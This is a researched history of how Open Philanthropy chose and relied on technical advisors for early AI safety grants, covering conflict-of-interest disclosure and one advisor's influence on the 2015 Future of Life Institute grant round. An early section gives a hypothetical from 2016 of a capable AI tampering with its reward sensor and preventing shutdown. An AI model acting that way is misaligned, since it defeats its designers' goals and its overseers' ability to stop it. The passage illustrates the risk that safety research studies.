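# Technical advisors and conflict-of-interest disclosure in early AI safety grantmaking

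## Who paid for early AI safety research, and why did they need outside judges?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. In the mid-2010s it was a very small field, and a handful of private donors supplied much of its money. The donors' staff had to choose which researchers and ideas to fund, often without the training to judge the technical merits, so they consulted researchers outside the staff, known as technical advisors. Some of these advisors were friends or colleagues of the staff or the applicants, so funders also had to decide how to handle conflicts of interest and how much to tell the public about them.

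Open Philanthropy was the main funder. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, which other bodies, most often Good Ventures, pay. Tuna and Moskovitz account for most of the grantmaking and cover the running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page. AI was one of many causes it supported, alongside farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of these donors, put its grants in the field at $330 million by 2023 and called it the field's main grantmaker.

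Elon Musk made the other large early gift in January 2015, when he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) describes the gift as funding for a global programme to keep AI beneficial. Most of it was for technical research and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge University centre that studies risks of human extinction. The institute ran a competition for the money that year, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. By May 2016 Musk had moved on from funding this kind of research and was putting his time, and significant funding, into OpenAI, then a new nonprofit AI company. Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder of similar size, so a researcher it turned down had few other places to seek funding.

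Some grantees worked in universities, such as those at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. Others ran small nonprofits. The best known, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, had revenue of $1,237,557 in 2014. One grantee, OpenAI, was an AI company. Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million, more than twenty times MIRI's 2014 revenue.

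### A subject without referees

The central worry in AI safety around 2015 was about the goals of AI systems. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, gave an example for non-technical readers. A reinforcement learning system learns by adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, such as the score in an Atari video game. A far more capable system, acting outside any game, might discover that the surest way to a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports it, and then to stop anyone from switching the system off. This would correctly solve the problem its designers had set, but it would probably be nothing like what they wanted. Testing might not reveal the danger, because the behaviour could appear only once the system had become sophisticated enough.

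Research meant to prevent such failures ranged from the practical to the very abstract. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) listed topics chosen by two scientific advisors, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. The two wanted research on systems that learn human values instead of relying on hand-written goals, that can tell reliable predictions from doubtful ones, that people can understand, and that keep working when circumstances change. These are all recognisable machine learning topics, whereas MIRI's programme drew more on mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than most machine learning did. The 2015 competition also included questions of law and economics.

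A funder of cancer research can send a proposal to oncologists, but it was less clear who could referee such varied work on AI safety. Karnofsky at first assumed that AI safety had equivalent experts, and that they had good reasons for their lack of concern which they had not bothered to explain. He changed his mind after getting to know the AI and machine learning communities. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that no mainstream field, academic or otherwise, was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The risks mix technical and social questions, do not correspond to any recognisable near-term problem, and do not naturally belong to any branch of computer science.

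Karnofsky had an interest in this claim, since it helped to justify relying on people his organisation already knew, but other evidence supports it. In the spring of 2016 his staff sought out AI and machine learning researchers they had no strong relationship with, including skeptics. They asked for 35 conversations and got 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Most of these people did not seem to have spent significant time on potential risks. The conversations were confidential, so Karnofsky's summary is the only account of them, and a few prominent researchers he suspected of being highly skeptical declined to talk. Campos and Schiff, writing as outsiders, describe the same gap: the field had no specialised curriculum, university programmes or record of proven success, so donors funded people who lacked the usual signals of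 credibility. Donors also could not judge much by results, because the catastrophes in question had not happened and might never happen.

Judges of early AI safety proposals needed enough technical skill to see whether a method could work, and a considered view of whether the work was relevant to machines that did not yet exist. Thousands of people had the technical skill, but very few had both.

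In his May 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that one of Open Philanthropy's principles for its work in this area was to integrate people with strong technical expertise deeply into it. A panel of experts had chosen the winners of the 2015 competition, and he said Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if the choice had fallen to its own nontechnical staff. He argued that AI and machine learning researchers were the best judges of which technical problems looked tractable and which researchers had impressive accomplishments. He added that promoting lines of research without the input and support of leading researchers could lead people to take the whole subject less seriously.

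The May principle and the September statement are in some tension. If machine learning researchers were the right judges of tractability and talent, but no field had expertise on the risks themselves, somebody still had to decide which researchers to trust about the risks. Karnofsky accepted this openly in another 2016 essay, *Hits-Based Giving*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would not defer to expert opinion as such, and that it had to be willing to side with particular experts when they disagreed.

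### The path of a grant

Advisors had no vote. A few members of staff handled the formal process, which Toner described in *Our Grantmaking So Far* in February 2016. A grant investigator, usually the program officer for the area, found out what the money would pay for, who else might fund the work, and what could go wrong. The investigator then wrote up these findings or presented them at a meeting, and asked for permission to express "strong interest" to the applicant. This early check spared applicants from preparing long documents for a grant that staff did not want to make. After getting permission, the investigator settled the details and dealt with colleagues' objections.

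Tuna and Karnofsky both had to approve a recommendation. Sometimes another staff member, who had no formal say, questioned the case intensively. How closely Tuna and Karnofsky looked depended on the area, the size of the grant and their trust in the investigator. The stated aim was for most decisions to rest eventually on the investigator's judgment. Open Philanthropy made this more exact in March 2017 with its 50/40/10 rule. Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40 per cent, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more, and up to 10 per cent could go ahead without meeting either test.

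From mid-2015, most of the money came from a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose host organisation has the final say over grants. The host's approval was a legal formality, but it is why Open Philanthropy "recommends" grants.

The investigator typically did not write the public grant page. After Tuna and Karnofsky had approved the basic ideas behind a grant, other staff adapted the internal write-up for publication. Karnofsky wanted this separation because he feared that investigators would otherwise avoid grants that were hard to justify in print. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes a later version of the procedure, in which communications staff draft the text, the investigator approves it, and the grantee may see it before publication. Because grant pages are written after the decision, and partly by people who did not make it, an advisor may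 have been involved even if the page does not mention one.

Toner listed no formal step for outside advisors, but they could influence a grant at several points. Before any application existed, they could shape the funder's idea of which problems mattered. In May 2016 Karnofsky reported that staff were working with several technical advisors to identify the most important known technical challenges, in the hope of offering substantial funding for work on them. Advisors could also help during the investigation. According to Open Philanthropy's page on the 2015 competition, Howie Lempel, the program officer, reviewed first-round applications with Amodei's assistance. Advisors could also speak directly to the people who approved grants, since Karnofsky himself took advice from friends. An opinion given early could enter the investigator's write-up, which the approvers might accept largely because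 they trusted the investigator.

### Four terms

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, defined it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional judgment. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's health or, for a grantmaker, the good that the money can do. An employee who buys the office's holiday gifts from a spouse's company has a conflict of interest even if the gifts are excellent and cheap. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* explains that a conflict exists whether or not it affects anyone's judgment, so saying that someone has one is not an accusation. It also counts favours to friends and colleagues as secondary interests,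 along with money, and says that policies focus on money mainly because it is easier to measure.

A judge has an intellectual conflict when they have a stake in an approach because it is their own or close to it. For example, a piano teacher who invented a fingering method has an intellectual conflict when judging a contest between pupils of that method and pupils of a rival one, even if no money or friendship is involved. *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* cites a definition from work on clinical guidelines, under which the conflict comes from academic activities that could attach a person to a particular point of view. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that training, experience and a personal interest in a topic are part of a scientist's primary role, and so are not conflicts in themselves. This objection has force, because a judge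 with no views on a subject is seldom a good judge of it. But it is a weaker defense of a funder's advisor, because other people rely on the advice.

Disclosure means telling others about a tie so that they can allow for it, as when an estate agent tells a buyer that the seller is her sister's husband or her brother. It can be public, such as a note on a grant page, or internal. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires internal disclosure: investigators must report potentially relevant relationships to the people who approve the grant. Both kinds leave the conflict in place, and the people informed must decide how much to discount what they are told.

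Recusal goes further than disclosure: the person steps out of the decision. This removes the conflict, but it also means deciding without that person's knowledge. A middle course is to bring in an independent reviewer. Open Philanthropy's later conflict of interest policy lists all three remedies, and it chooses between them partly according to whether reasonable alternative reviewers are available.

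### The difficulty of a small field

Independent judges were hard to find in AI safety. The people able to judge a proposal had usually worked with the applicant, become friends with them, or built a competing research programme. People without these conflicts were likely to be unfamiliar with the subject.

Karnofsky conceded in *Hits-Based Giving* that his and his staff's ties to effective altruism greatly raised the risk of bias. He and many of his staff belonged to the movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and they had many friends in it. But he refused to make friends recuse themselves from advising him, because he would lose some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He argued that if a few great successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does, missing one is worse than funding several failures, and a strict rule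 against conflicts will sometimes make a funder miss one.

As safeguards, Karnofsky said that staff would tell decision-makers about their ties, look hard for opposing views, ask themselves how their relationships might distort their judgment, and consult colleagues who had no such ties. Key staff would also try to understand the most important issues for themselves, as far as practical. These measures are sensible, but the last two were probably weakest in technical AI work. Colleagues without ties to the field were likely to lack the training too, and it is hard to judge for oneself whether a piece of mathematics will matter in thirty years. Karnofsky did not claim that the risk was gone, and in his May post he listed among his reservations that the funder's closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community might together form an "echo chamber".

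His outreach that spring had shown that machine learning researchers without close ties to Open Philanthropy would talk to it, so the dilemma was only partial. These researchers could have checked whether a proposal was technically sound, but they were busy, and most had given the risks little thought. For advice on which technical problems mattered most, Open Philanthropy began with "close contacts" and planned to consult more people later.

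## Who were the technical advisors, and how were they chosen?

Open Philanthropy named four outside researchers as technical advisors on AI between 2015 and 2017: Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic, a leading AI company), Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano. For much of that period, not all four worked at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Their employers also changed while they were advising, which affects what each had at stake.

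The earliest record dates from 27 October 2013, when Amodei and Steinhardt joined Karnofsky at a meeting with MIRI about its strategy. According to MIRI (2014), Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and Steinhardt a graduate student in computer science, both at Stanford University. Neither worked for an AI company. Karnofsky's organisation described the two as its main advisors on AI risk in a 2015 report on the subject. By then, Amodei had become a research scientist at the Silicon Valley AI lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company, while Steinhardt was still a PhD student.

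Amodei had no post at any AI company in 2013, but by May 2016 he and Olah both worked at Google Brain, Google's group for deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. By September, when Open Philanthropy announced its grant to MIRI, Amodei had moved to OpenAI. MIRI (2016) listed Olah at Google Brain and the other two advisors at universities, Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. Six months later Christiano was at OpenAI too. On the page for its $30 million grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy (2017) stated that two of its technical advisors, Amodei and Christiano, were researchers there.

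### Friends before advisors

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the advisors he had spoken with most about the future of AI were Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, and that all three were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He described no search, application or selection panel. He added that they were relatively junior and not a representative sample of researchers, and that relying on them too heavily carried risks.

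Amodei and Steinhardt seem to have been Karnofsky's friends before they were called science advisors. In the edited transcript of the 2013 meeting, published by MIRI (2014), Karnofsky said he had called the meeting because the three of them often talked about MIRI's decisions and thought them bad strategy. He admitted that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. MIRI introduced the visitors as members of the effective altruism community. Only the 2015 report, looking back on the same meeting, called Amodei and Steinhardt science advisors.

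Friends in AI also helped change Karnofsky's mind about whether AI risk had any recognised experts. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay, he recalled that he met more people who worked in AI after moving to San Francisco in 2013. He came to think that his friends' colleagues were largely uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss those topics. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines much more capable than people could escape human control. Karnofsky's friends in AI research gave him the impression that many of its points were new to their colleagues.

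Karnofsky did not name these friends, though Amodei and Steinhardt were probably among them. They helped persuade him that no established field had the relevant expertise, which made the advice of thoughtful friends more valuable. His case for relying on his friends therefore came partly from them, though he had other evidence that the expertise was lacking, including the weak public criticism of Bostrom's book and a 2015 conference on AI risk.

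Christiano probably became an advisor in a different way. Karnofsky did not list him among the three friends, although by March 2017 Karnofsky was sharing a house with Christiano and Amodei. In his other post of May 2016, Karnofsky cited a series of Christiano's blog posts on an approach to reducing accident risk. Open Philanthropy later wrote that Christiano had been thinking about the relevant topics for longer than any of its other advisors, and he had collaborated with MIRI. He seems to have been chosen for his safety research, but Open Philanthropy did not explain there how or when he became an advisor.

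### Credentials and terms

Karnofsky considered his three friends to be clearly on the cutting edge of AI research, and gave his evidence in a footnote on the Open Philanthropy website. Amodei had co-authored a paper at Baidu that *MIT Technology Review* listed as a top breakthrough of 2015. Olah had co-authored a paper that drew popular attention for a way of visualising the "thought process" of neural networks. Steinhardt had published nine papers at prominent computer science conferences and was the lead organiser of a workshop that year at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

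These are strong records for people early in their careers, and good evidence that the three could do machine learning. But two of the three entries rest on press attention, and none concerns forecasting or judging other people's proposals. On those points readers had to trust Karnofsky's assessment. He wrote that his view depended on believing that the advisors were among the stronger researchers in their fields, thought sensibly about what machines would find hard, and accurately reported which of their opinions other researchers shared. He had formed these beliefs through extensive interaction, and saw no way for an outsider to reach them except by building similar relationships of trust with technical advisors or becoming an expert.

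Open Philanthropy published little about the terms of the advisors' work. Karnofsky's two May 2016 posts and the OpenAI grant page don't mention a fee, a contract, a period of service or a rule about which grants an advisor should stay out of. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy contracted with Daniel Dewey in 2015 to survey the field, before Dewey became its program officer for AI, but he didn't describe the four advisors as contracted. They may have helped without pay, as friends, but his wording is weak evidence of this because he could have called them friends without mentioning payment. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy removed most of its public relationship disclosures, which may have included some details about the advisors.

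### Advice about the whole field

Amodei helped to review applications to the 2015 competition, but much of the advisors' influence was outside particular grants. They suggested research topics for the 2015 report, and Amodei also proposed that AI used to manage a country's military could upset nuclear deterrence, and that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks. The staff also consulted him when judging the credentials of people who had signed an open letter on AI safety. In several footnotes, the report discloses that a claim came from a conversation with Amodei, or with both men, and that they had approved the paragraph. This was good practice because readers could see whose opinion they were reading.

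The report also listed published notes from one conversation each with three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. The staff had held many informal conversations with Amodei and Steinhardt. The senior academics' views were easier for readers to check, but the two junior researchers had far more time to influence the staff. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was still relying on its advisors for broad judgments, and it said their views were a large part of why it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two labs that best fitted its idea of an important industry partner.

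### The core open problems

The advice with the widest effect was about when transformative AI might arrive. Karnofsky used "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI's priority depended partly on how likely this was within 20 years, by 2036.

Karnofsky first looked at surveys and trends. In the survey he found most useful, by Müller and Bostrom, prominent researchers estimated when there would be a 10 per cent chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But Karnofsky thought the respondents had answered off the cuff, and people who engage with such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology. He learned little from trends in computing power about when machines would gain particular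 abilities.

He put much more weight on an exercise by his advisors. Over several months, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt drafted a document on "core open problems" in AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that seemed important and that people could do but researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. The three also discussed lines of research that might solve these problems. Transformative AI was probably a long way off if machines needed a separate breakthrough for each human skill, but it might come much sooner if a few general methods could solve most of the list. Open Philanthropy then held a meeting at its offices with the three friends and three other early-career researchers from leading institutions, and all six then refined the document.

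Karnofsky published only his impression of the results. The list of problems was not clearly long, although the group might have missed many. Several problems might share a solution, and further improvement of deep learning might solve many of them. None clearly required decades of trial and error. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where one can name several difficult steps that involve slow experiments. One possible obstacle was unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), which could prove very difficult and slow the whole field. Taken together, the participants' personal estimates suggested a probability of at least 10 per cent by 2036.

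Karnofsky adopted the same figure. He held with moderate confidence that the probability was at least 10 per cent, and with high confidence that it was at least 1 per cent. He acknowledged that he could have settled on a much lower number if the advisors had found a larger and more diverse set of problems or given different odds, and that the surveys and trends alone would not have justified his view. Without this view, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority. In 2016 high priority meant a larger bet on AI than on other focus areas, mainly in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Six early-career researchers, three of them his close friends, therefore had considerable influence on how Open Philanthropy, which also worked on prisons, pandemics and farm animals, used its time that year.

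The exercise had weaknesses as a forecast. The same six people drew up the list, judged how hard the problems were and gave the odds, and their opinions were not independent because they had been discussing the question together. Karnofsky would ideally have brought in leading researchers from many fields and perhaps used the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see what the others said and then revise. He thought that this might take years or not be feasible at all. The researchers had to know the latest work, be comfortable with probabilities and be willing to spend a lot of time on speculation that was unlikely to help their careers. The last condition would exclude those who thought the whole question silly. Karnofsky had suspected survey respondents of too much enthusiasm, and this suspicion applies at least as strongly to his own group.

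An advisor's own work also appeared among the evidence. Karnofsky's post included a list of recent advances, which Dewey compiled using the technical advisors' sense of what had impressed or surprised academic researchers. One entry was Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system that beat trained humans on three of four transcription tasks. Amodei was the first-named author of the paper. The result deserved its place on the list. A footnote cites the paper under Amodei's name, but Karnofsky did not point out the connection.

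The forecast has held up well so far. In 2016 Karnofsky understood that logical and symbolic reasoning were difficult to combine with deep learning. By late 2026 systems built on deep learning have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A single outcome cannot confirm an estimate of "at least 10 per cent", and ten years of the forecast period remain. But the advisors' view that a few general methods might take AI a long way fits the past decade better than the rival view that progress would need a very large number of specialised insights. The forecast does not show whether the advisors could judge other people's research proposals fairly, which is a different skill.

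### Testing the circle's views on outsiders

Karnofsky's staff held 25 conversations with outside researchers in the spring of 2016 and met only a couple of strong skeptics, fewer than they had expected. Most of the researchers seemed generally supportive of Open Philanthropy's views and goals, though Karnofsky cautioned that they would not necessarily endorse everything he had written. The conversations made him slightly more positive about the plans.

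This result deserves only modest weight, for several reasons. The prominent researchers who declined to talk were probably more critical than those who agreed. Karnofsky's staff were generally within a couple of degrees of separation of the people they approached, and the conversations were often short of time. Staff discussed their high-level conclusions, while the details of the core open problems remained within the advisors' group. An outsider could therefore say that 10 per cent sounded too high, but could hardly argue that the list had left out a particular problem.

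Researchers may also be polite to a funder. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, Karnofsky repeated a joke that a philanthropist never again tells a bad joke, because everyone laughs. He said that if people are afraid to criticise him, he may be doing the wrong thing and never learn about it. This is one reason to choose friends as advisors, since a close friend with a job elsewhere may find it easier to tell him he is wrong.

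These conversations could have exposed an obvious technical mistake or a claim that most of the field thought absurd. They exposed neither, which is reassuring. They were much less likely to reveal a blind spot that the advisors and staff shared, such as a habit of finding the same kinds of research promising.

Karnofsky worried about an "echo chamber", though he did not consider the problem fatal. He had met three of his advisors through the effective altruism community, so agreement between the advisors and the community was weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. In his essay on changing his mind, he counted it in the community's favour that its preferred causes had also done well under Open Philanthropy's own criteria, but either real foresight or an echo chamber would produce that agreement. He also considered whether a changing social circle had influenced his opinions, and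 judged it a relatively minor factor.

The circle did not agree about everything. Open Philanthropy regarded MIRI as part of the effective altruism community, but Amodei and Steinhardt joined Karnofsky in criticising MIRI's strategy in 2013, and in 2016 the advisors were skeptical or uncertain about the relevance of its research. The worry about an echo chamber therefore applies more strongly to the shared belief that AI risk deserved a great deal of attention than to opinions about particular research programmes.

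### Later careers

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with Daniela Amodei and several others who had left OpenAI. In 2026, as its chief executive, he published the essay *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*. Olah also co-founded Anthropic and led its research on what happens inside neural networks. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and in 2024 co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI safe, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

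## How much did one advisor change the 2015 Future of Life Institute grants?

Most of the advisors' influence is hard to measure, but for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, Open Philanthropy later published how many proposals Amodei had argued for and how many of them won grants. Its staff believed that four of the 37 winning projects would have dropped out early without him.

### From the call to the 37 grants

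The institute issued its call for proposals on 22 January 2015, offering about $6 million of Musk's $10 million. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), research projects could expect roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and a new centre for AI policy up to $1.5 million. Proposals had to aim to make AI more robust or beneficial, and work on making it more capable did not qualify. Reviewers were to rate proposals by expected benefit per dollar and give priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable.

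Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a CV. A panel screened these, and the institute invited the most promising applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them. The ranking determined the winners, though the panel could adjust budgets.

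The response was large for such a small field. On 30 March, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, reported in *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) that about 300 applicants had requested a total of about $100 million. He wrote that the institute had invited roughly the strongest quarter to the second round, which makes about 75. The panel met in late June, and on 1 July the institute announced 37 grants: 32 for research projects, four for conferences and education, and one for a centre. The centre, led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford, received $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the money awarded.

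The Future of Life Institute's dollar totals differ slightly. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, the individual grants listed in that report add up to about $6.7 million, and the institute's current web page gives $6.5 million. The number of grants is 37 in every version, so it is a safer base than the dollar total for measuring Amodei's share.

### What the institute published about its reviewers

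The Future of Life Institute did not publish its reviewers' names. Its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) called this standard practice and described the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors with some people from industry. The annual report gives a total of 16 reviewers. Amodei's place on the panel is public because Open Philanthropy disclosed it.

Anonymity protects reviewers from pressure by disappointed applicants, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest. The call, the FAQ and the annual report contain no rule on whether a reviewer could judge a friend, colleague or rival. The institute may have applied an unpublished rule, since it promised a process like that of the major US scientific funding agencies, which have such rules.

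GiveWell's grant page listed ties between its staff and several applicants, and noted that one applicant was a paid scientific advisor to Open Philanthropy. Steinhardt, by then an advisor alongside Amodei, received $88,050 for a summer programme. Christiano, whom Open Philanthropy also came to name as an advisor, received $50,000 to study how an AI system could act as a human overseer would have wanted. These documents do not show whether Amodei helped judge either proposal.

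### A donor on the panel

Open Philanthropy joined the competition as a possible donor. In its later review of the grant, it said a major reason for considering a contribution was the hope that the institute would give it a larger role in the process. The institute did give it a larger role. Amodei joined the review panel, and Lempel helped with logistics and the final decisions. Near the end of the first round, Open Philanthropy raised the possibility of a grant and could then also comment on which proposals should go forward.

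Lempel, who had read the first-round proposals with Amodei's help, concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded. Musk's conditions made the shortage worse. The institute had to spend his money at $2 million a year for three years, so it could not use the whole sum if it funded many one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's money had no such limit. Lempel also helped redesign the budgets of several grants, in some cases spreading them over three years, and his colleagues thought about ten projects would have lost some value without this work.

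Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the June meeting, concentrated on the proposals their money would affect, and settled on $1,186,000, which was enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest.

Open Philanthropy also found that the institute's two roles conflicted. The institute had reason to point out weak proposals as a partner in choosing good research, but it also had reason to make the whole set look strong because it was raising funds. The conflict appeared in the first round, when the institute asked roughly how much Open Philanthropy was likely to contribute so that it could decide how many applicants to invite. To help Open Philanthropy answer, the institute estimated the number of high-quality proposals from a poll of its reviewers. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015)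 records that the staff thought the proposals strong overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied.

This is a good argument for having an advisor like Amodei. The staff could check the estimate only because the institute had shared the proposals and someone on their side had the technical knowledge to understand them. Because Amodei answered to the donor, he had no need to flatter the grant competition. But this arrangement also gave his opinions extra weight, because the institute was hoping for money from the organisation he advised while he was recommending proposals, and his fellow reviewers may have known this.

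### Eleven proposals

Amodei argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and 10 of them did. Of those 10, four won grants and the panel rejected four. The other two were either rejected or withdrawn, but Open Philanthropy's notes did not record which. The table shows these numbers beside those for the whole competition.

| Stage | All proposals | Proposals Amodei argued for |
|---|---|---|
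| First round | about 300 | 11 |
| Invited to the second round | about 75 | 10 |
| Funded | 37 | 4 |
| Share of invited proposals funded | about 49% | 40% |

The four grants were about 11 per cent of the 37 awarded. Open Philanthropy was not certain, but its impression was that none of the 10 proposals would have reached the second round without Amodei's support, so it thought it reasonable to attribute the four grants largely to its own involvement. It did not name the projects, so their total value is uncertain. Leaving out Bostrom's centre, the four smallest grants come to about $131,000 and the four largest to about $1.1 million. Four research projects of average size would have cost about $600,000, or 9 per cent of the total.

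The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Amodei's effect was smaller if some of the 10 proposals would have advanced anyway. It could have been larger because the count covers only his advocacy in the first round and leaves out any influence he had on the ranking of other proposals, including those he opposed. Open Philanthropy thought it possible, though unlikely, that he had kept money from projects that would have harmed the field. The budget was limited, so money for his four projects probably came at the expense of other applicants or of larger grants to the other winners.

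Open Philanthropy's money affected more grants than Amodei's advocacy. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when it decided to contribute. Its $1,186,000 comes to about $148,000 for each of the eight, almost exactly the average for a research project. In 2015 the staff thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded these projects without the extra money. In the later review they were less sure, and thought the institute might have funded some of them by cutting other grants. Open Philanthropy did not state whether any of Amodei's four were among the eight, so if both estimates are right, the money and the advocacy together account for between eight and twelve of the 37 grants.

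### Do four successes show good judgment?

Open Philanthropy reasoned that Amodei's presence on the panel was likely beneficial because four of the proposals he had supported won grants. Lempel and Dewey also left the panel's meetings with the impression that his participation had been valuable.

The inference is unsound because the second round was not an independent test. Amodei was on the review panel, and Lempel's and Dewey's impressions suggest that he took an active part in its meetings. Someone who argued for a proposal in March will probably still favour it in June, and colleagues who heard the argument may remember it. The outcome therefore partly measures how persuasive he was, and does not prove that his judgment was good.

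The advisor's influence had limits, because the panel turned down at least four proposals he supported. If his colleagues had simply deferred to him, or had wanted to please a possible donor, more of the proposals he backed would probably have been funded.

The success rate is also hard to interpret. Four of the ten proposals Amodei chose won grants, compared with about half of all invited proposals. A random draw of ten invited proposals would contain four or fewer winners about 40 per cent of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. By Open Philanthropy's account, the panel was about to drop these ten, so they should have been weaker than the rest. It is a respectable result that they did nearly as well as proposals that advanced on their own.

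The published numbers are consistent with three explanations. Amodei may have seen merit that other reviewers had missed. The first round may have been a crude filter, since a 500-word summary gives a reviewer little to go on, and any ten proposals rescued from just below the line might have done equally well. His support in the second round may also have made up for real weaknesses in the proposals.

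Lempel and Dewey, who drew the inference, were judging how well their own work had gone. Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact for the competition, and Dewey had helped the institute to run it. Staff at the institute also reviewed the text before publication. These ties do not make the review dishonest, and it includes several unflattering details. Lempel thought the benefits of taking part had been worth the money, but was less confident that they had been worth the substantial time he spent.

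### How good were the projects?

The research results are a better test of Amodei's judgment than the panel's choices, since a panel can choose a project that later fails. Open Philanthropy reviewed the first-year reports after the projects had been running for a year and a half. Of the eight projects that had been below the funding line, six appeared to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is encouraging for the extra money, but the grantees wrote those reports themselves. Open Philanthropy also published no similar count for the 29 projects above the line, so the eight may have done better or worse than the others.

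Dewey thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy did not say whether these included any of the four that Amodei had supported, and the matching number may be a coincidence. Nine more projects seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly.

It was less enthusiastic about other groups of grants. It probably would not have wanted to fund the six policy and strategy projects. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. It did expect two grants connected with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, to be valuable. These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 grants, so at least eight grants have no published assessment.

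Dewey had low confidence in his ratings because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. The review also used the funder's own standards, so a high rating partly meant that a project resembled what Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors already wanted to support. Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that some researchers were presenting work they would have done anyway as safety research.

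Some evidence suggests that Amodei's preferences did not dominate the round. According to GiveWell's page, the winning projects somewhat under-represented deep learning, his own field. One likely cause was pressure to keep budgets small. On the advice of first-round reviewers, the institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win, although the call had given that figure as the approximate minimum. Ten of the 32 research grants were for less than $100,000. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing for reasons like this, and some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the rounds. Budget decisions may therefore have affected the mix of topics as much as any single reviewer did.

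### A fairer test

The simplest check would have been to have the outside experts who reviewed the full proposals score all 75 or so without knowing which ones Amodei had supported. The institute could then have compared his ten with the others before the panel met, to see whether his choices were strong on paper. If the panel later ranked them higher than the outside experts had, that would be a sign that his presence had helped them. Some of the material for this check may still exist, because the institute shared the panel's written reports with Open Philanthropy.

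Later results would be a better guide to the quality of the research. Reviewers who did not know which four projects were funded because of Amodei could judge what all 37 produced. His judgment would have added something if the four did better than the projects that would otherwise have been funded, even if they did not beat the average winner. The winners nearest the funding cutoff best represent those projects.

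The Future of Life Institute has already published some of the data needed to compare the projects. Its *2016 Annual Report* counts 43 peer-reviewed papers and lists papers under the grantees who produced them. MIRI's project has six, while about half of the 37 grantees have none. Paper counts are a poor measure of whether research made AI safer, and they are unfair to grants for conferences or teaching, but they would be a start. With only four projects in one group, even a careful comparison could detect only a large difference. Open Philanthropy kept the projects anonymous to protect their reputations, so only people who know the names could make the comparison.

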